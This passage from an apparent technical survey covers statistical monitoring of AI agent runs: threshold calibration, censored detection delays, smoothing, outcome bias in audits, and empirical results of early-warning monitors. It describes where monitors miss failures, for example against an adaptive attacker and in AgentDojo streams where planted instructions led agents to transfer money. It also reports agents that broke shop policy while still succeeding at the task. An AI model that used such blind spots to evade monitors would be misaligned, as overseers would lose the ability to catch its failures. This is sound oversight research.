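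The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the company might have drawn, but the company has only one set. With continuous scores, the true false alarm rate is between about 2% and 9% for 90% of sets, and above 5% for somewhat over 40% of them. Gao therefore asks for 95% confidence that the rate is within budget. For a 5% budget, this takes at least 59 independent healthy runs, with the threshold at the largest maximum of the 59. With 99 runs, the threshold would be the second-largest maximum instead of the fifth-largest, which makes the alarm less sensitive. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent healthy cases, too few even for a 10% budget, and Gao set no threshold.

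Huang and colleagues tested a 10% false alarm budget on new runs. The false alarm rate was between 10.8% and 13.1% on τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, and between 7.2% and 9.1% on WebArena, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks. They set the τ²-Bench threshold using 718 healthy runs and tested it on another 718. With samples of that size, the typical error from chance is about 1.6 percentage points, so chance could explain most of the excess over 10%.

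Gao's test on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents meet malicious instructions planted in the data they read, gave a worse result. Thresholds meant to give a 10% false alarm rate gave 18.7% and 20.0% on new cases. Gao counted a false alarm if any safe attempt among ten tries at the same task triggered an alarm, so these are not rates for single runs. But the thresholds were set using the same way of counting, so it doesn't explain why the rates were about double the target.

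The symmetry argument holds only if the new run could swap places with any of the old ones without anyone being able to tell, a property statisticians call exchangeability. It fails when the company installs a new model that writes longer reasoning, adds a tool that returns more errors, or starts giving the agent harder tasks. Healthy runs may then score higher than before, which increases false alarms. If they score lower, the monitor misses more failures, and nobody notices because an absence of alarms is also what people expect from a healthy agent. The later section on real agent runs covers how much calibration is lost between models.

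Smaller mistakes also break the symmetry. The company must finish building the monitor before it scores the healthy runs, since a monitor tuned on those runs will fit them too well. Ten attempts at one task do not count as ten independent runs. The company must also keep collecting some uninterrupted runs, because it cannot tell whether a run stopped by an alarm would have ended well.

Even when the overall false alarm rate is right, most false alarms may fall on one kind of run. Suppose half of the company's healthy runs last 40 steps and half last 400. With a single CUSUM threshold that gives a 5% false alarm rate overall, the alarm would go off on about 1% of the short runs and 9% of the long ones. If the company knows beforehand which tasks take longer and has enough healthy runs of each kind, it can set a separate threshold for the longer tasks.

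### Failures that end before the alarm

A run that goes wrong late may finish before the evidence reaches the alarm threshold. We then know only that the detection delay is longer than the time the run had left when it went wrong. Statisticians call this right-censoring, and it also happens when a medical trial ends while some patients are still alive.

Leaving these runs out makes a monitor look faster than it is. In the invoicing example, a threshold of 5 needs about 10 steps of evidence on average. If every failure began ten steps before the end of its run, roughly 40% of them would end without an alarm, and a report based only on the alarms that did sound would put the average delay at about seven steps. Dubey found that most failed runs ended within three steps of going wrong, which suggests that censoring is common with real agents, and this CUSUM would catch hardly any of those runs.

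The bias can even reverse a comparison. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) tests detectors on streams of attempts to get round a model's safety training. The attack sources that were hardest to detect tended to have the shortest median delays, because their few detections mostly happened early and by chance. The paper therefore reports the detection rate and the delay separately.

Averages over caught failures are still common. DreamGuard averages its warning time only over runs in which it intervened before the hazard, and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which studies robot monitoring, averages its lag only over the failures it detected. Both also report how well the monitor detects failures, and readers need to look at the two figures together. Huang and colleagues count a missed failure as a lead of zero. This prevents a monitor from looking better because its misses were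 left out, but the average then doesn't show whether a monitor warns late or often fails to warn.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) gives a worked example of censoring using recorded AgentDojo results. Each of the 96 streams consisted of four banking tasks, each run in a fresh environment. In 48 streams, an attacker planted instructions to transfer money or change a password. The other 48 had no attack. After each task, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the attacker's goal, and the monitor received only this yes-or-no result.

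Singh replayed the results through two monitors:

| Monitor | Attacked streams caught | Mean delay when caught | Streams censored | Violations before the alarm or the end, per stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 31 of 48 | 2.68 tasks | 17 | 1.56 |
| Mixture | 25 of 48 | 2.36 tasks | 23 | 1.56 |

The fixed monitor compares a violation rate of 50% with a normal rate of 5%, while the mixture monitor averages over many possible rates. The mixture monitor had a shorter delay, but it caught six fewer streams and let through just as many violations. Even if the fixed monitor had caught all 17 of its censored streams on a fifth task, its mean delay would have been 3.5 tasks instead of 2.68.

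Neither monitor raised a false alarm in the 48 streams without an attack, but this is limited evidence that false alarms are rare. The fixed monitor needs at least two violations to raise an alarm, since one adds 2.3 to the evidence and the threshold is 3.0. The unattacked streams had no recorded violations, so they could not have set it off. Zero false alarms in 48 streams is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The replay provides little evidence about monitors that read an agent's steps, because it used one checked outcome per task, available only after the harm was done. Without a monitor, the attacked streams averaged 2.00 violations, and either alarm prevented fewer than one in four of these.

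Singh also ran a live version with 24 tasks per stream, against an attacker that knew the monitor's rule and current total. The mixture monitor stopped 45 of 48 streams and cut violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per stream. The fixed monitor stopped 38 and allowed 4.71 violations per stream. The longer streams gave the evidence time to build up. However, violations fell partly because streams under the mixture monitor completed only about 12 of their 24 tasks on average.

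It is fairer to report speed as the share of all failures caught within 5, 10 or 20 steps of onset, with missed failures counted in the total. Huang and Veeravalli measure delay similarly, as the number of steps within which the alarm sounds with, say, 95% probability, for any onset that leaves that many steps in the run.

### Many runs at once

A company with 500 healthy runs of 40 steps a day monitors 20,000 healthy steps. At a γ of 940, it should expect about 21 false alarms a day. Halme and Koivunen point out that setting γ separately for each stream roughly controls the total number of false alarms in a given period. The company can therefore choose γ based on how many alarms its reviewers can handle. If the number of runs doubles, it must double γ to keep the same daily total, which adds only a step or two of delay.

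A stricter aim would be to keep the daily chance of any false alarm at 5%. Each run could then have only about a 0.01% chance of one, which requires a γ of about 400,000. The average delay would be 22 steps, longer than the invoicing run lasts after its onset. This standard is too strict for most live monitoring.

The company could instead control the expected share of alarms that are false, known as the false discovery rate. Shiryaev's rule makes this fairly easy because it tracks the probability that a run has already gone wrong. Halme and Koivunen describe a result that using the same probability threshold for every stream is enough to control the rate. If the alarm goes off when the probability reaches 90%, at most 10% of alarms are false on average, however rare failures are. This guarantee depends on correct assumptions about the failure rate and score distributions.

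The problem is harder without an assumed failure rate. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) prove in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* that any procedure with a finite γ has a worst-case false discovery rate of 100%. Even if nothing ever goes wrong, an alarm eventually sounds, and someone who waits for the first alarm and then reports it will have reported only false alarms. Setting γ to 10,000 lengthens the wait but doesn't lower the worst-case rate.

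They propose an error limit that grows in proportion to the expected monitoring time. A user who wants an error of at most 10% and expects to monitor for 1,000 steps would set the limit at 0.01% per step. Their main procedure runs an e-detector on each stream and lowers the threshold as more streams look suspicious. If ten runs show strong evidence together, each needs only a tenth of the evidence that one run would need alone. This suits a fault that hits many agents at once, such as a broken tool. In their simulations with changes at fixed times, the procedure reported more of the real changes than a time-adjusted CUSUM did, and sooner.

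The choice of which error rate to control depends on who handles the alarms and what each alarm triggers. If an alarm interrupts the user who started the run, the false alarm rate per run is the natural choice, because that user sees only their own runs. A team of reviewers with limited hours needs a limit on false alarms per day. The share of alarms that are false matters most when each alarm triggers a drastic action, such as shutting an agent down. This share is meaningful only over a long period, because on a day without failures every alarm is false, however good the monitor is.

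### Figures to report

A report on a live monitor should state:

- the false alarm rate per healthy run, with the number of healthy runs tested and their typical length
- how the threshold was set, including the number of healthy runs behind it and the agent version, tools and tasks they came from
- the share of all failures caught before the run ended, and the share caught within a stated number of steps from onset
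- the delay among caught failures, with the number of censored runs beside it
- the precision at the failure rate expected in actual use, which may be far lower than the rate in the test
- the expected number of alarms per day, true and false.

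## What later evidence adds to a judgement

A live alarm evaluates the edit at step 21 of the invoicing run using the first 21 steps, or a few more if the decision can wait. An auditor can evaluate the same edit using all 40 steps. The later steps help a great deal with some questions and not at all with others, and a two-state model is enough to show which.

### Filtering and smoothing

Suppose a run is either healthy or failed. It starts healthy, fails with a fixed chance ρ at each step, and stays failed from then on. The overseer can't see the state directly and sees only the evidence from each step, which depends only on the state at that step. This is a hidden Markov model.

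Filtering gives *p*ₜ, the chance that the run has failed by step *t*, judged on steps 1 to *t*. Shiryaev's alarm rule tracks the same probability, so the forward recursion is the update already given for that rule, with *L*ₜ as the likelihood ratio of step *t*:

*q*ₜ = *p*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − *p*ₜ₋₁)ρ

*p*ₜ = *q*ₜ*L*ₜ / (*q*ₜ*L*ₜ + 1 − *q*ₜ)

Smoothing gives *s*ₜ, the chance that the run had failed by step *t*, judged on the whole record. At the last step it equals the filtered chance. From there a backward pass works towards the start:

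*s*ₜ = *s*ₜ₊₁ × *p*ₜ / *q*ₜ₊₁

The fraction is the chance that a run in the failed state at step *t* + 1 had already failed at step *t*. Evidence from step *t* + 1 onward can't change that fraction, because a run that has just failed produces the same kind of later evidence as one that failed long ago. Later evidence therefore affects the verdict on step *t* only by changing the verdict on step *t* + 1.

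The standard textbook *Bayesian Filtering and Smoothing* (Särkkä and Svensson, 2023) gives the general equations, which allow any number of states and any moves between them. Leonard Baum and his colleagues developed hidden Markov models in the 1960s. For quantities that vary continuously, such as the position of a car, the counterpart of the backward pass is the Rauch–Tung–Striebel smoother of 1965, which works backwards through the output of the Kalman filter, published in 1960.

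### Six steps worked through

An example run has six steps, a 0.05 chance of failure at each step, and likelihood ratios of 0.5, 0.5, 3, 1, 3 and 3. Steps 1 and 2 look healthy, step 4 is uninformative, and steps 3, 5 and 6 look like failure.

| Step | Ratio *L* | Before the step's evidence, *q* | Filtered, *p* | Smoothed, *s* | Chance that onset was here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
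| 2 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.03 |

At step 3, after two good signs and one bad one, the live monitor estimates the chance of failure at 0.22. The backward pass starts from 0.81 at step 6. Multiplying by 0.56/0.58 gives 0.78 for step 5, then by 0.26/0.30 gives 0.68 for step 4, and then by 0.22/0.26 gives 0.58 for step 3. The last column shows the rise in the smoothed chance from one step to the next. Step 3 is the most likely point for the failure to have begun, at 0.32, and there is a 0.19 chance that the run never failed.

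The two methods must agree at step 6, the last step, because there is no later evidence to add. Given the same evidence, hindsight helps an auditor date a failure and judge earlier steps, but it doesn't improve the verdict at the last step. An auditor who has only the evidence a good live monitor had at step 40 should be no more confident than the monitor was that the run had failed.

How much later evidence improves estimates of earlier steps varies a lot between problems. In one of Särkkä and Svensson's simulations, which tracks a car from noisy position readings, the typical error falls from 0.43 with filtering to 0.27 with smoothing. In another, which tracks the changing state of a communication channel, the share of wrong guesses falls only from 11% to 8%.

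### Outcomes and extra effort

Audits often reach better final verdicts than live monitors. One reason, unrelated to hindsight, is that they can use evidence that doesn't exist until the run is over, such as acceptance tests, customer complaints, or money missing from an account. Suppose the six-step run is followed by a test that 90% of failed runs and 10% of healthy runs fail. A failed test multiplies the odds of failure by nine, raising the probability of failure from 0.81 to 0.97. A pass lowers it to 0.32.

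The same test provides much less information about when the run failed. A failed test raises the probability that the run had failed by step 3 from 0.58 to 0.70. Even a failed result from a perfect test would raise it only to 0.72.

The other reason is that an auditor can put in more effort. The auditor has hours for a run that the live monitor had to score in seconds, and can use a larger judge model or look up what a command does. If a closer reading of step 4 changed its ratio from 1 to 5, the final chance of failure would be 0.95 instead of 0.81. But a live monitor that read step 4 equally closely at the time would also have reached 0.95 by step 6. When an audit does better because of this extra effort, the solution may be to improve the live monitor.

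Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, separated effort from evidence in a simulated customer-support desk. The test set had 100 correct runs and 300 copies with one planted fault each. In 200 of the copies the fault, such as a refund without the required eligibility check, left the agent's final reply unchanged. The same judge model then worked under three set-ups:

- Shown only the customer's request and the final reply, it flagged these faults exactly as often as it flagged the correct runs behind them, so it detected nothing.
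- Shown every step but asked only about the reply, it flagged the faulty runs 69 percentage points more often than the correct ones.
- Shown every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones.

The evidence was the same in the last two set-ups, so the remaining 31 points came from the instruction to look. Using more computation alone, by taking a majority vote over three readings, produced no measurable improvement. The tests used scripted faults and a fairly small model, so the percentages won't carry over to real agents.

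None of those judges had evidence of the outcome either. A final reply is only the agent's own account of its work, and in the invoicing run that account was wrong.

### Waiting a few steps

Fixed-lag smoothing is the middle course between a live verdict and a full audit. The monitor judges each step after a set number of further steps. For step 3 of the example, the chance of failure depends on the wait as follows:

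| Steps waited | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the run had failed by step 3 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

The first step of waiting gains nothing here because step 4 is uninformative.

Waiting does not help the overseer decide whether to stop the run. At step 6, that decision should use the filtered chance that the run has failed by then, which is 0.81, rather than the 0.58 for step 3. Fixed-lag smoothing is useful when the overseer can delay the effect of one action while the agent keeps working. For example, if the agent wrote an email to a customer at step 3, the system could hold it in an outbox until step 6 and then decide whether to send it. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on trade-offs covered later in the discussion of dividing review.

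A short wait provides most of the benefit of later evidence when strong evidence comes soon after the step being judged. Later evidence can raise the chance that the run failed at step 3 to at most 0.22/0.26, or 0.85, because the run might have failed at step 4 instead. If step 4 had shown a clear symptom with a ratio of 20, waiting one step would have raised the chance to 0.74, most of the way to that limit.

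Short waits also do well when the state changes quickly, because distant steps then carry little information about the present one. For a quantity that drifts at random, with as much variance per step as the error in each measurement, Särkkä and Svensson's equations give an error variance of 0.62 with no wait, 0.47 after one step, and 0.45 with the whole record. These figures are in units of the measurement error variance. Waiting one step therefore gives 85% of the benefit of using the whole record. Shue, Anderson and Dey prove a related result in *Exponential Stability of Filters and Smoothers for Hidden Markov Models*, showing that the influence of distant parts of the record on filters and fixed-lag smoothers decays exponentially.

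A lasting failure with weak symptoms is slow to detect. In the invoicing run, the first symptom came three steps after the bad edit, so waiting fewer than three steps would have added little to the judgement. Most of Dubey's failed runs ended within three steps of going wrong, so waiting three steps in those runs is the same as waiting for the end.

### More evidence helps on average

Later evidence can make an overseer less certain. In the six-step example, the live estimate at step 3 indicated that the run was probably healthy, and the later steps cast doubt on that. Let *X* be 1 if the run had failed by step 3 and 0 if not. If the estimated probability that *X* is 1 is *p*, the remaining variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is also the expected squared error of the estimate. At step 3 the variance is 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.17. With all six steps it rises to 0.58 × 0.42, or about 0.24.

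What does hold is a statement about averages, and it follows from the law of total variance. If *E* is the evidence so far and *F* is the evidence still to come, then:

Var(*X* | *E*) = E[Var(*X* | *E*, *F*) | *E*] + Var(E[*X* | *E*, *F*] | *E*)

The left side is the present uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty that will remain once *F* is known. The second measures how much *F* is expected to change the estimate. Because the second term is a variance, it can't be negative, so the average remaining uncertainty is never larger than the present uncertainty, and it is smaller whenever *F* could change the estimate.

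To put numbers on this, suppose that 60% of healthy steps have a ratio of 0.5, 25% have a ratio of 1, and 15% have a ratio of 3. For failing steps the shares are 30%, 25% and 45%. Standing at step 3, the overseer can work out what step 4 might bring:

| Ratio at step 4 | Chance of seeing it | New estimate for step 3 | Variance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52% | 0.13 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.22 | 0.173 |
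| 3 | 23% | 0.44 | 0.246 |

The average remaining variance falls from 0.173 to 0.157, and would fall to 0.146 after a second step. The average falls even though one of the three possible results leaves the overseer less certain than before.

This guarantee applies to the best estimate, one that uses the right probabilities and weighs all the evidence correctly. Real audits can get both the probabilities and the weighing wrong, and even a perfect audit can leave the onset uncertain.

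### Why the date stays uncertain

Even a very long record does not pin down the onset exactly. Hinkley (1969) showed this in *Problems Associated with Points of Discontinuity* for the natural estimate, the onset that makes the whole record most probable. As the record grows in both directions, the spread of this estimate's error levels off above zero.

The invoicing run shows why. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the trouble began at step 21 or step 23. Under both theories, steps 1 to 20 were healthy and steps 23 to 40 were failing, so only the scores at steps 21 and 22 can help the auditor choose between them. With the bell curves from the CUSUM example, those two scores will point to the wrong starting step about 24% of the time. Adding a thousand failing steps to the end of the run would not change that error rate.

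Hinkley calculated the spread of the error for bell curves:

| Shift in mean, in standard deviations | Exact step | Within 2 steps | Within 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 64% | 84% |
| 2 | 64% | 94% | 99% |

His figures assume an endless record, but they are accurate for short runs too. Fotopoulos, Jandhyala and Khapalova (2010), in *Exact asymptotic distribution of change-point mle for change in the mean*, derived an exact formula and checked it against 500,000 simulated records per case. One case matches the invoicing run, with 40 observations, a change after the 20th, and a shift of one standard deviation. The distribution of simulated errors differed from the formula's by about 1% in total probability. When they also estimated the two means from the record, the difference rose to about 9%.

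The last time a CUSUM was at zero gives the same onset estimate as Hinkley's if the monitor runs to the end of the record and assumes the correct size of shift. Hinkley found that assuming the wrong size makes the estimate biased and more variable.

The spread helps the company decide how far to roll back. If it restores its files to the estimated onset and the estimate is too late, some bad edits will remain. With a shift of one standard deviation, going back eight steps before the estimate removes every bad edit in about 96% of runs. With a shift of two, going back only two steps before the estimate does so in slightly more runs. A larger margin discards more good work, so stronger evidence also lets the company keep more of it.

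An auditor who wants to date the onset more accurately therefore needs more information about the steps near it. The auditor can get this by reading those steps more closely or by running restart experiments like those of Shen and colleagues. The section on auditing finished runs covers how accurately auditors locate failures in practice.

When failures are rarer, a live alarm needs a higher threshold and so takes longer to sound. The error in dating a failure afterwards doesn't grow in this way, because it depends only on the evidence around the onset. Shue, Anderson and De Bruyne, in *Asymptotic smoothing errors for hidden markov models*, found that as changes of state become rarer, the smoothing error shrinks in proportion to their rate. This is what one would expect if each change leaves the state uncertain for a fixed number of steps around it.

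### When the model is wrong

All the probabilities so far depend on a model of how runs fail, and if that model is wrong, later evidence can make an estimate worse. Suppose the agent in the example retried the same command, so the error at step 6 was just a repeat of the error at step 5. The repeat carries no new information, so its ratio should be 1, and the correct estimates are 0.42 for step 3 and 0.58 for step 6. An auditor who counts the repeat as new evidence gets estimates that are too high, 0.58 and 0.81.

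A wrong failure rate affects the estimate of whether a run failed much more than the estimate of when it failed. If the true chance of failure per step is 0.01 instead of 0.05, the final chance that the run has failed is 0.42 instead of 0.81. But given that the run did fail, the chance that it failed at step 3 is about 40% with either rate. So an auditor with a poor idea of how often runs fail can still estimate when a known failure happened, but should be careful about concluding that a run failed.

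Errors of this second kind don't build up as the record gets longer. *Consistent estimation of the filtering and marginal smoothing distributions* (De Castro, Gassiat and Le Corff, 2015) bounds the error in filtered and smoothed probabilities by the error in the model's estimated parameters, and the bound is the same at every step. The bound does not apply to a model with the wrong structure, such as one that treats repeated errors as independent or has no way for a run to recover. The two-state model here wrongly leaves out recovery, since agents sometimes repair their own work.

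### Reviewers who know how it ended

Knowing the outcome can also distort a review, depending on what the reviewer is trying to find out. A reviewer who wants to know whether the run had gone wrong by step 3 can use the outcome as evidence, with smoothing to determine its weight. But to judge whether the monitor should have raised an alarm at step 3, or whether the agent's choice was reasonable, the reviewer should use only what was available then. The filtered probability that the run had gone wrong was 0.22, so a monitor with an alarm threshold of 0.5 was right not to raise an alarm, even though later evidence made it more likely than not that the run had already failed.

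People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. In five experiments reported in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave students descriptions of medical decisions and money gambles, along with how each had turned out. The students knew they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, but they still rated the thinking as better, or the decision maker as more competent, when the result was good. The first experiment had only 20 participants, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it with 692 in a preregistered study, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, and again found that outcomes affected the ratings.

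This bias can make audits of agents too harsh or too lenient. A reviewer who knows that the invoicing run failed may call the edit at step 21 careless, although it looked like any other edit at the time. A reviewer who knows that a run succeeded may overlook a skipped safety check. The second mistake is probably more dangerous, because nobody is likely to reopen a successful run.

AI judges have a similar weakness. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists among known biases a tendency to overlook faulty reasoning steps and look only at whether the final result is correct. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that information about an earlier evaluation also changes a judge's score. Neither a warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect, though the researchers tried these remedies on only one combination of model and task.

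A judge that checks the facts for itself can still be misled by a false report. In a case from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges inspected the same database migration and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One of them had also received a false note from a supposed expert who had pre-screened the run, and that judge still marked the run as a failure.

A live alarm in the case file is a similar cue to that note. If the company shows its audit judge which runs set off the alarm, the judge may repeat the monitor's mistakes, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

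The simplest protection is to review in two passes. The reviewer first reads the trajectory without the outcome or any earlier verdict, and writes down the step at which they would have intervened. They see the test results and complaints only in the second pass, and use them to decide whether and when the run failed. The Colorado Division of Probation Services (2019) similarly advises its case reviewers to consider what was known at the time of a decision before commenting on it. The first pass is easy to enforce with AI judges, because the company controls exactly what goes into the prompt. The company also has to cut the end of the trajectory, since an agent's last message often reveals how the run turned out.

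## How well early warnings work on real agent runs

In 2026 several groups tested live monitors on real agent runs. A monitor can do well on one kind of failure and miss another almost completely, so anyone choosing a monitor needs to know which failures the researchers tested and what they counted as a catch.

Many of the studies report AUROC, the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen failed run above a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on any threshold, so a monitor with a good AUROC can still make a poor alarm. In one of the tests below, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.745 caught fewer than 5% of failures.

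### A monitor of outward behaviour

Dubey's monitor needs no examples of failure and makes no model calls. At each step it takes in three groups of numbers: a summary of the step's text, the agent's uncertainty about its own words, and facts about the action, such as the tool used and any error. A small network trained only on healthy runs predicts the next step's numbers, and the monitor compares the prediction error with the usual error in healthy runs. A separate CUSUM (cumulative sum) adds up the errors for each group. The highest of the three totals triggers the alarm, because averaging them would dilute a change that appears in only one group.

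The study covers 2,823 runs, 770 of them with real tools. Dubey injected failures at known steps and reports detection in up to nine collections of runs:

| Injected failure | Share detected | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Looping | 48–100% | high in almost every collection |
| Tool errors that cause further errors | 17–100% | at least 55% in seven of nine collections |
| Abrupt goal drift | 66–86% | in four of five collections |
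| Badly formed tool results | 5–50% | |
| Wrong document retrieved | 0–20% | |

The monitor detects odd behavior well but often misses failures in which the agent behaves normally while using bad material. Its perfect score on corrupted context, mentioned at the start, came from a single collection. Adding nine measures of content, such as whether a search result is relevant to the query, raised detection of content failures from 27% to 58%. Every version that scored steps by how surprising they were missed slow goal drift.

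The monitor needs time to accumulate evidence. Dubey compared it with a rule that takes much less compute, has no memory and measures only how far each step lies from typical healthy ones. The monitor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher than the rule's when three or fewer steps were left after onset, 14 points higher with four to eight steps left, and 40 points higher with nine or more. The monitor's detection rate was 38% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, and 57% for a local model, but Gemini's runs ended sooner after onset. Among runs with similar time left, the rates were 53% and 56%.

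In AFTraj-2K, the outside collection, 61% of the 771 failed runs ended within three steps of going wrong, which left little time for a warning. Only 53 left nine steps or more. The monitor caught 51% of those 53, compared with 17% for the rule without memory. Neither caught any failures that left three steps or fewer. Overall, the monitor caught 4.8% of failures at a 5% false alarm budget, about as many as random alarms would catch, even though its AUROC was 0.745.

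The monitor failed when Dubey moved it to another model without recalibrating it. Dubey calibrated it on one open model, Qwen 2.5, and used it on another, Llama 3.1, with the same tasks, tools and injected failures. The AUROC was 0.527, and 75% of healthy runs set off an alarm. After recalibration on Llama's own healthy runs, the AUROC was 0.885. Fitting the monitor takes only 1.7 seconds, but someone has to notice that the model has changed and collect new healthy runs. A company whose provider updates models without notice should treat any sudden change in the alarm rate as a possible calibration problem.

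### Fixed checks and repair

Dubey also wrote fixed checks that need no calibration. One recomputes the total in the agent's answer from the tool results. Another checks whether the agent made every tool call the task requires. On the same runs, at the normal sampling temperature, the first check caught 60% of failures and the two together caught 96%, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. The statistical monitor caught 54% and raised 11 false alarms.

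Dubey had written the checks after looking at failures from those runs, so a fairer test used 120 new runs. The checks caught 54% and 93%, again with no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. Zero false alarms in 127 healthy runs overall is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of a little over 2%. The bigger limitation is that the tasks had totals to recompute and a known list of required calls. Nobody could write such a list for the invoicing repair without already knowing where the bug was.

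The check on totals also can't run until the agent states its answer, so it is more a last check before delivery than an early warning. A third check, which works earlier, tests whether each tool result has a form the tool can return. It caught 46% of corrupted-context runs and 44% of looping runs, nearly always within one step of onset, and flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs.

An alarm is only useful if something can then be done. Dubey took 55 wrong runs, rolled each back to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, and let the agent continue from there with different amounts of help:

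| What the agent received after the rollback | Runs recovered |
|---|---|
| nothing, only a fresh attempt | 16% |
| an instruction to use the calculator | 28% |
| an instruction to check its work | 36% |
| the finding, with values | 36% |
| the name of the failed check, without values | 45% |

After a correction for testing five kinds of help, only the 45% result is clearly better than a fresh attempt. With 55 runs, the gap between 45% and 36% could easily be chance. The detailed finding included the correct total in 26 of the 55 runs, but this still didn't help the agent more than the name of the check alone. Over all 120 runs, the best method raised the success rate from 52% to 73% without making any correct run fail.

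This result depends on the checks having raised no false alarms. A monitor that flags 17% of healthy runs would roll many of them back and might spoil some. In a small live test with 25 runs, retrying after a behavioural alarm fixed four of five cases of goal drift but no other type of failure. When a tool was broken, the retry got the same broken result, and the alarm helped by stopping a looping agent after 10 steps instead of 30.

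### Predictors trained on past outcomes

A company that keeps its old runs usually knows how they ended. Huang and colleagues trained PrefixGuard on the outcomes of about 62,000 runs from four benchmarks. After each step, a recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of the steps so far, estimates the probability that the run will end in failure within a chosen number of further steps, called the warning horizon.

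At a nominal false alarm budget of 10%, PrefixGuard caught 56% to 93% of failures on average across horizons, depending on the benchmark. The table compares the shortest horizon with an unlimited one. Lead is expressed as a share of the run, and missed failures count as zero.

| Benchmark | Average steps | Recall, 3-step horizon | Lead | Recall, unlimited horizon | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
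| WebArena (web browsing) | 9 | 51% | 4% | 66% | 40% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 16 | 99.7% | 17% | 88% | 55% |
| SkillsBench (varied tasks) | 32 | 74% | 6% | 70% | 56% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 37 | 96% | 22% | 88% | 62% |

With a three-step horizon, the network learns from the last few steps of failed runs, where the signs of failure are usually obvious. It catches many failures, but late. With a longer horizon, the training data also label earlier prefixes as failing, although many of them look normal. The alarm comes sooner, but the labels are noisier, and recall fell on three of the four benchmarks.

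High recall can be almost useless if the warnings come late. One baseline, a standard statistical method for finding unusual combinations of events, caught every failure on three benchmarks, but its average lead was only 4% to 8% of the run, or about one to three steps. By then the agent has usually done most of the damage it will do.

PrefixGuard's advantage seems to come mostly from reading more of each step. The strongest baseline was also a recurrent network, but it received only each tool's name and status, while PrefixGuard also reads the arguments and results. Removing the running summary made little difference, and on two benchmarks the simpler network did slightly better.

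Training on outcomes misses runs that break a rule but still get the right result, because those runs count as successes. To find them, Huang and colleagues condensed the monitor's view of a run into a small diagram of states and combined it with five rules from a shop's policies. One rule allows an agent to cancel only pending orders, and another requires refunds to go to the original payment method or the customer's gift card. After checking every flagged violation against the original record, they found 21 rule-breaking runs among 265 successes and 19 among 94 failures. In five of the 21, the shop's software had never rejected the forbidden action, so its own controls had a gap.

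How early a warning can come depends on when the evidence appears. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) had three leading models rate every turn of failed runs on five benchmarks, two with agents and three with dialogues. Only 5% to 11% of turns were highly relevant to the failure, and the first of them came 59% to 84% of the way through. In a 40-step agent run, that would mean two to four highly relevant steps, with the first between about step 24 and step 34. The models saw the complete runs and may have chosen the wrong turns, but the overall pattern agrees with how quickly the AFTraj-2K runs ended.

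Baidya and colleagues built a predictor around this pattern. It first learns from complete runs how much each turn contributed to the outcome, then learns to estimate those contributions from an unfinished run. It combines the strongest contributions with an ordinary prediction. Its best accuracy on customer-support dialogues was 81%, compared with 70% for the ordinary prediction alone. On the two agent benchmarks, the gain was only about two points. Asking GPT-5.2 for an opinion at every turn cost between 1,103 and 3,749 times as much per decision.

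The other way to deal with late evidence is to correct the training labels. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* labels a failed run as failing only from the first uncorrected error. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, this reduced the false alarm rate on successful runs from around 90% to 28%. The comparison somewhat favors the corrected labels, because a model trained on final outcomes gives higher scores throughout. Setting that model's threshold from healthy runs would probably remove part of the difference.

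The web monitor caught about 44% of failures when false alarms were limited to 20% of successful runs. Simple counts of repeated actions, loops and errors accounted for nearly all of this performance. Asking the agent the same question ten times at each step and checking whether its answers agreed added little. The monitor also worked on website categories absent from its training data, with almost no loss of AUROC. This doesn't contradict Dubey's finding that a monitor failed to transfer between models, because the agents were the same for the training categories and the new ones.

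### Hard tasks and failing runs

PrefixGuard's longest lead times look too good. With an unlimited horizon on TerminalBench, it raised the alarm with about 71% of the run still to come in the runs it caught. Work by Baidya and colleagues suggests that telling evidence appears later than that. The early alarms are probably due to differences in task difficulty, since a monitor can predict failure from the start on a hard task without detecting anything wrong in the run.

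Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, measured how much this matters. In their example, an agent attempts two coding tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores every attempt by its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. Its AUROC within either task is only 0.5, because it gives every attempt at the same task the same score.

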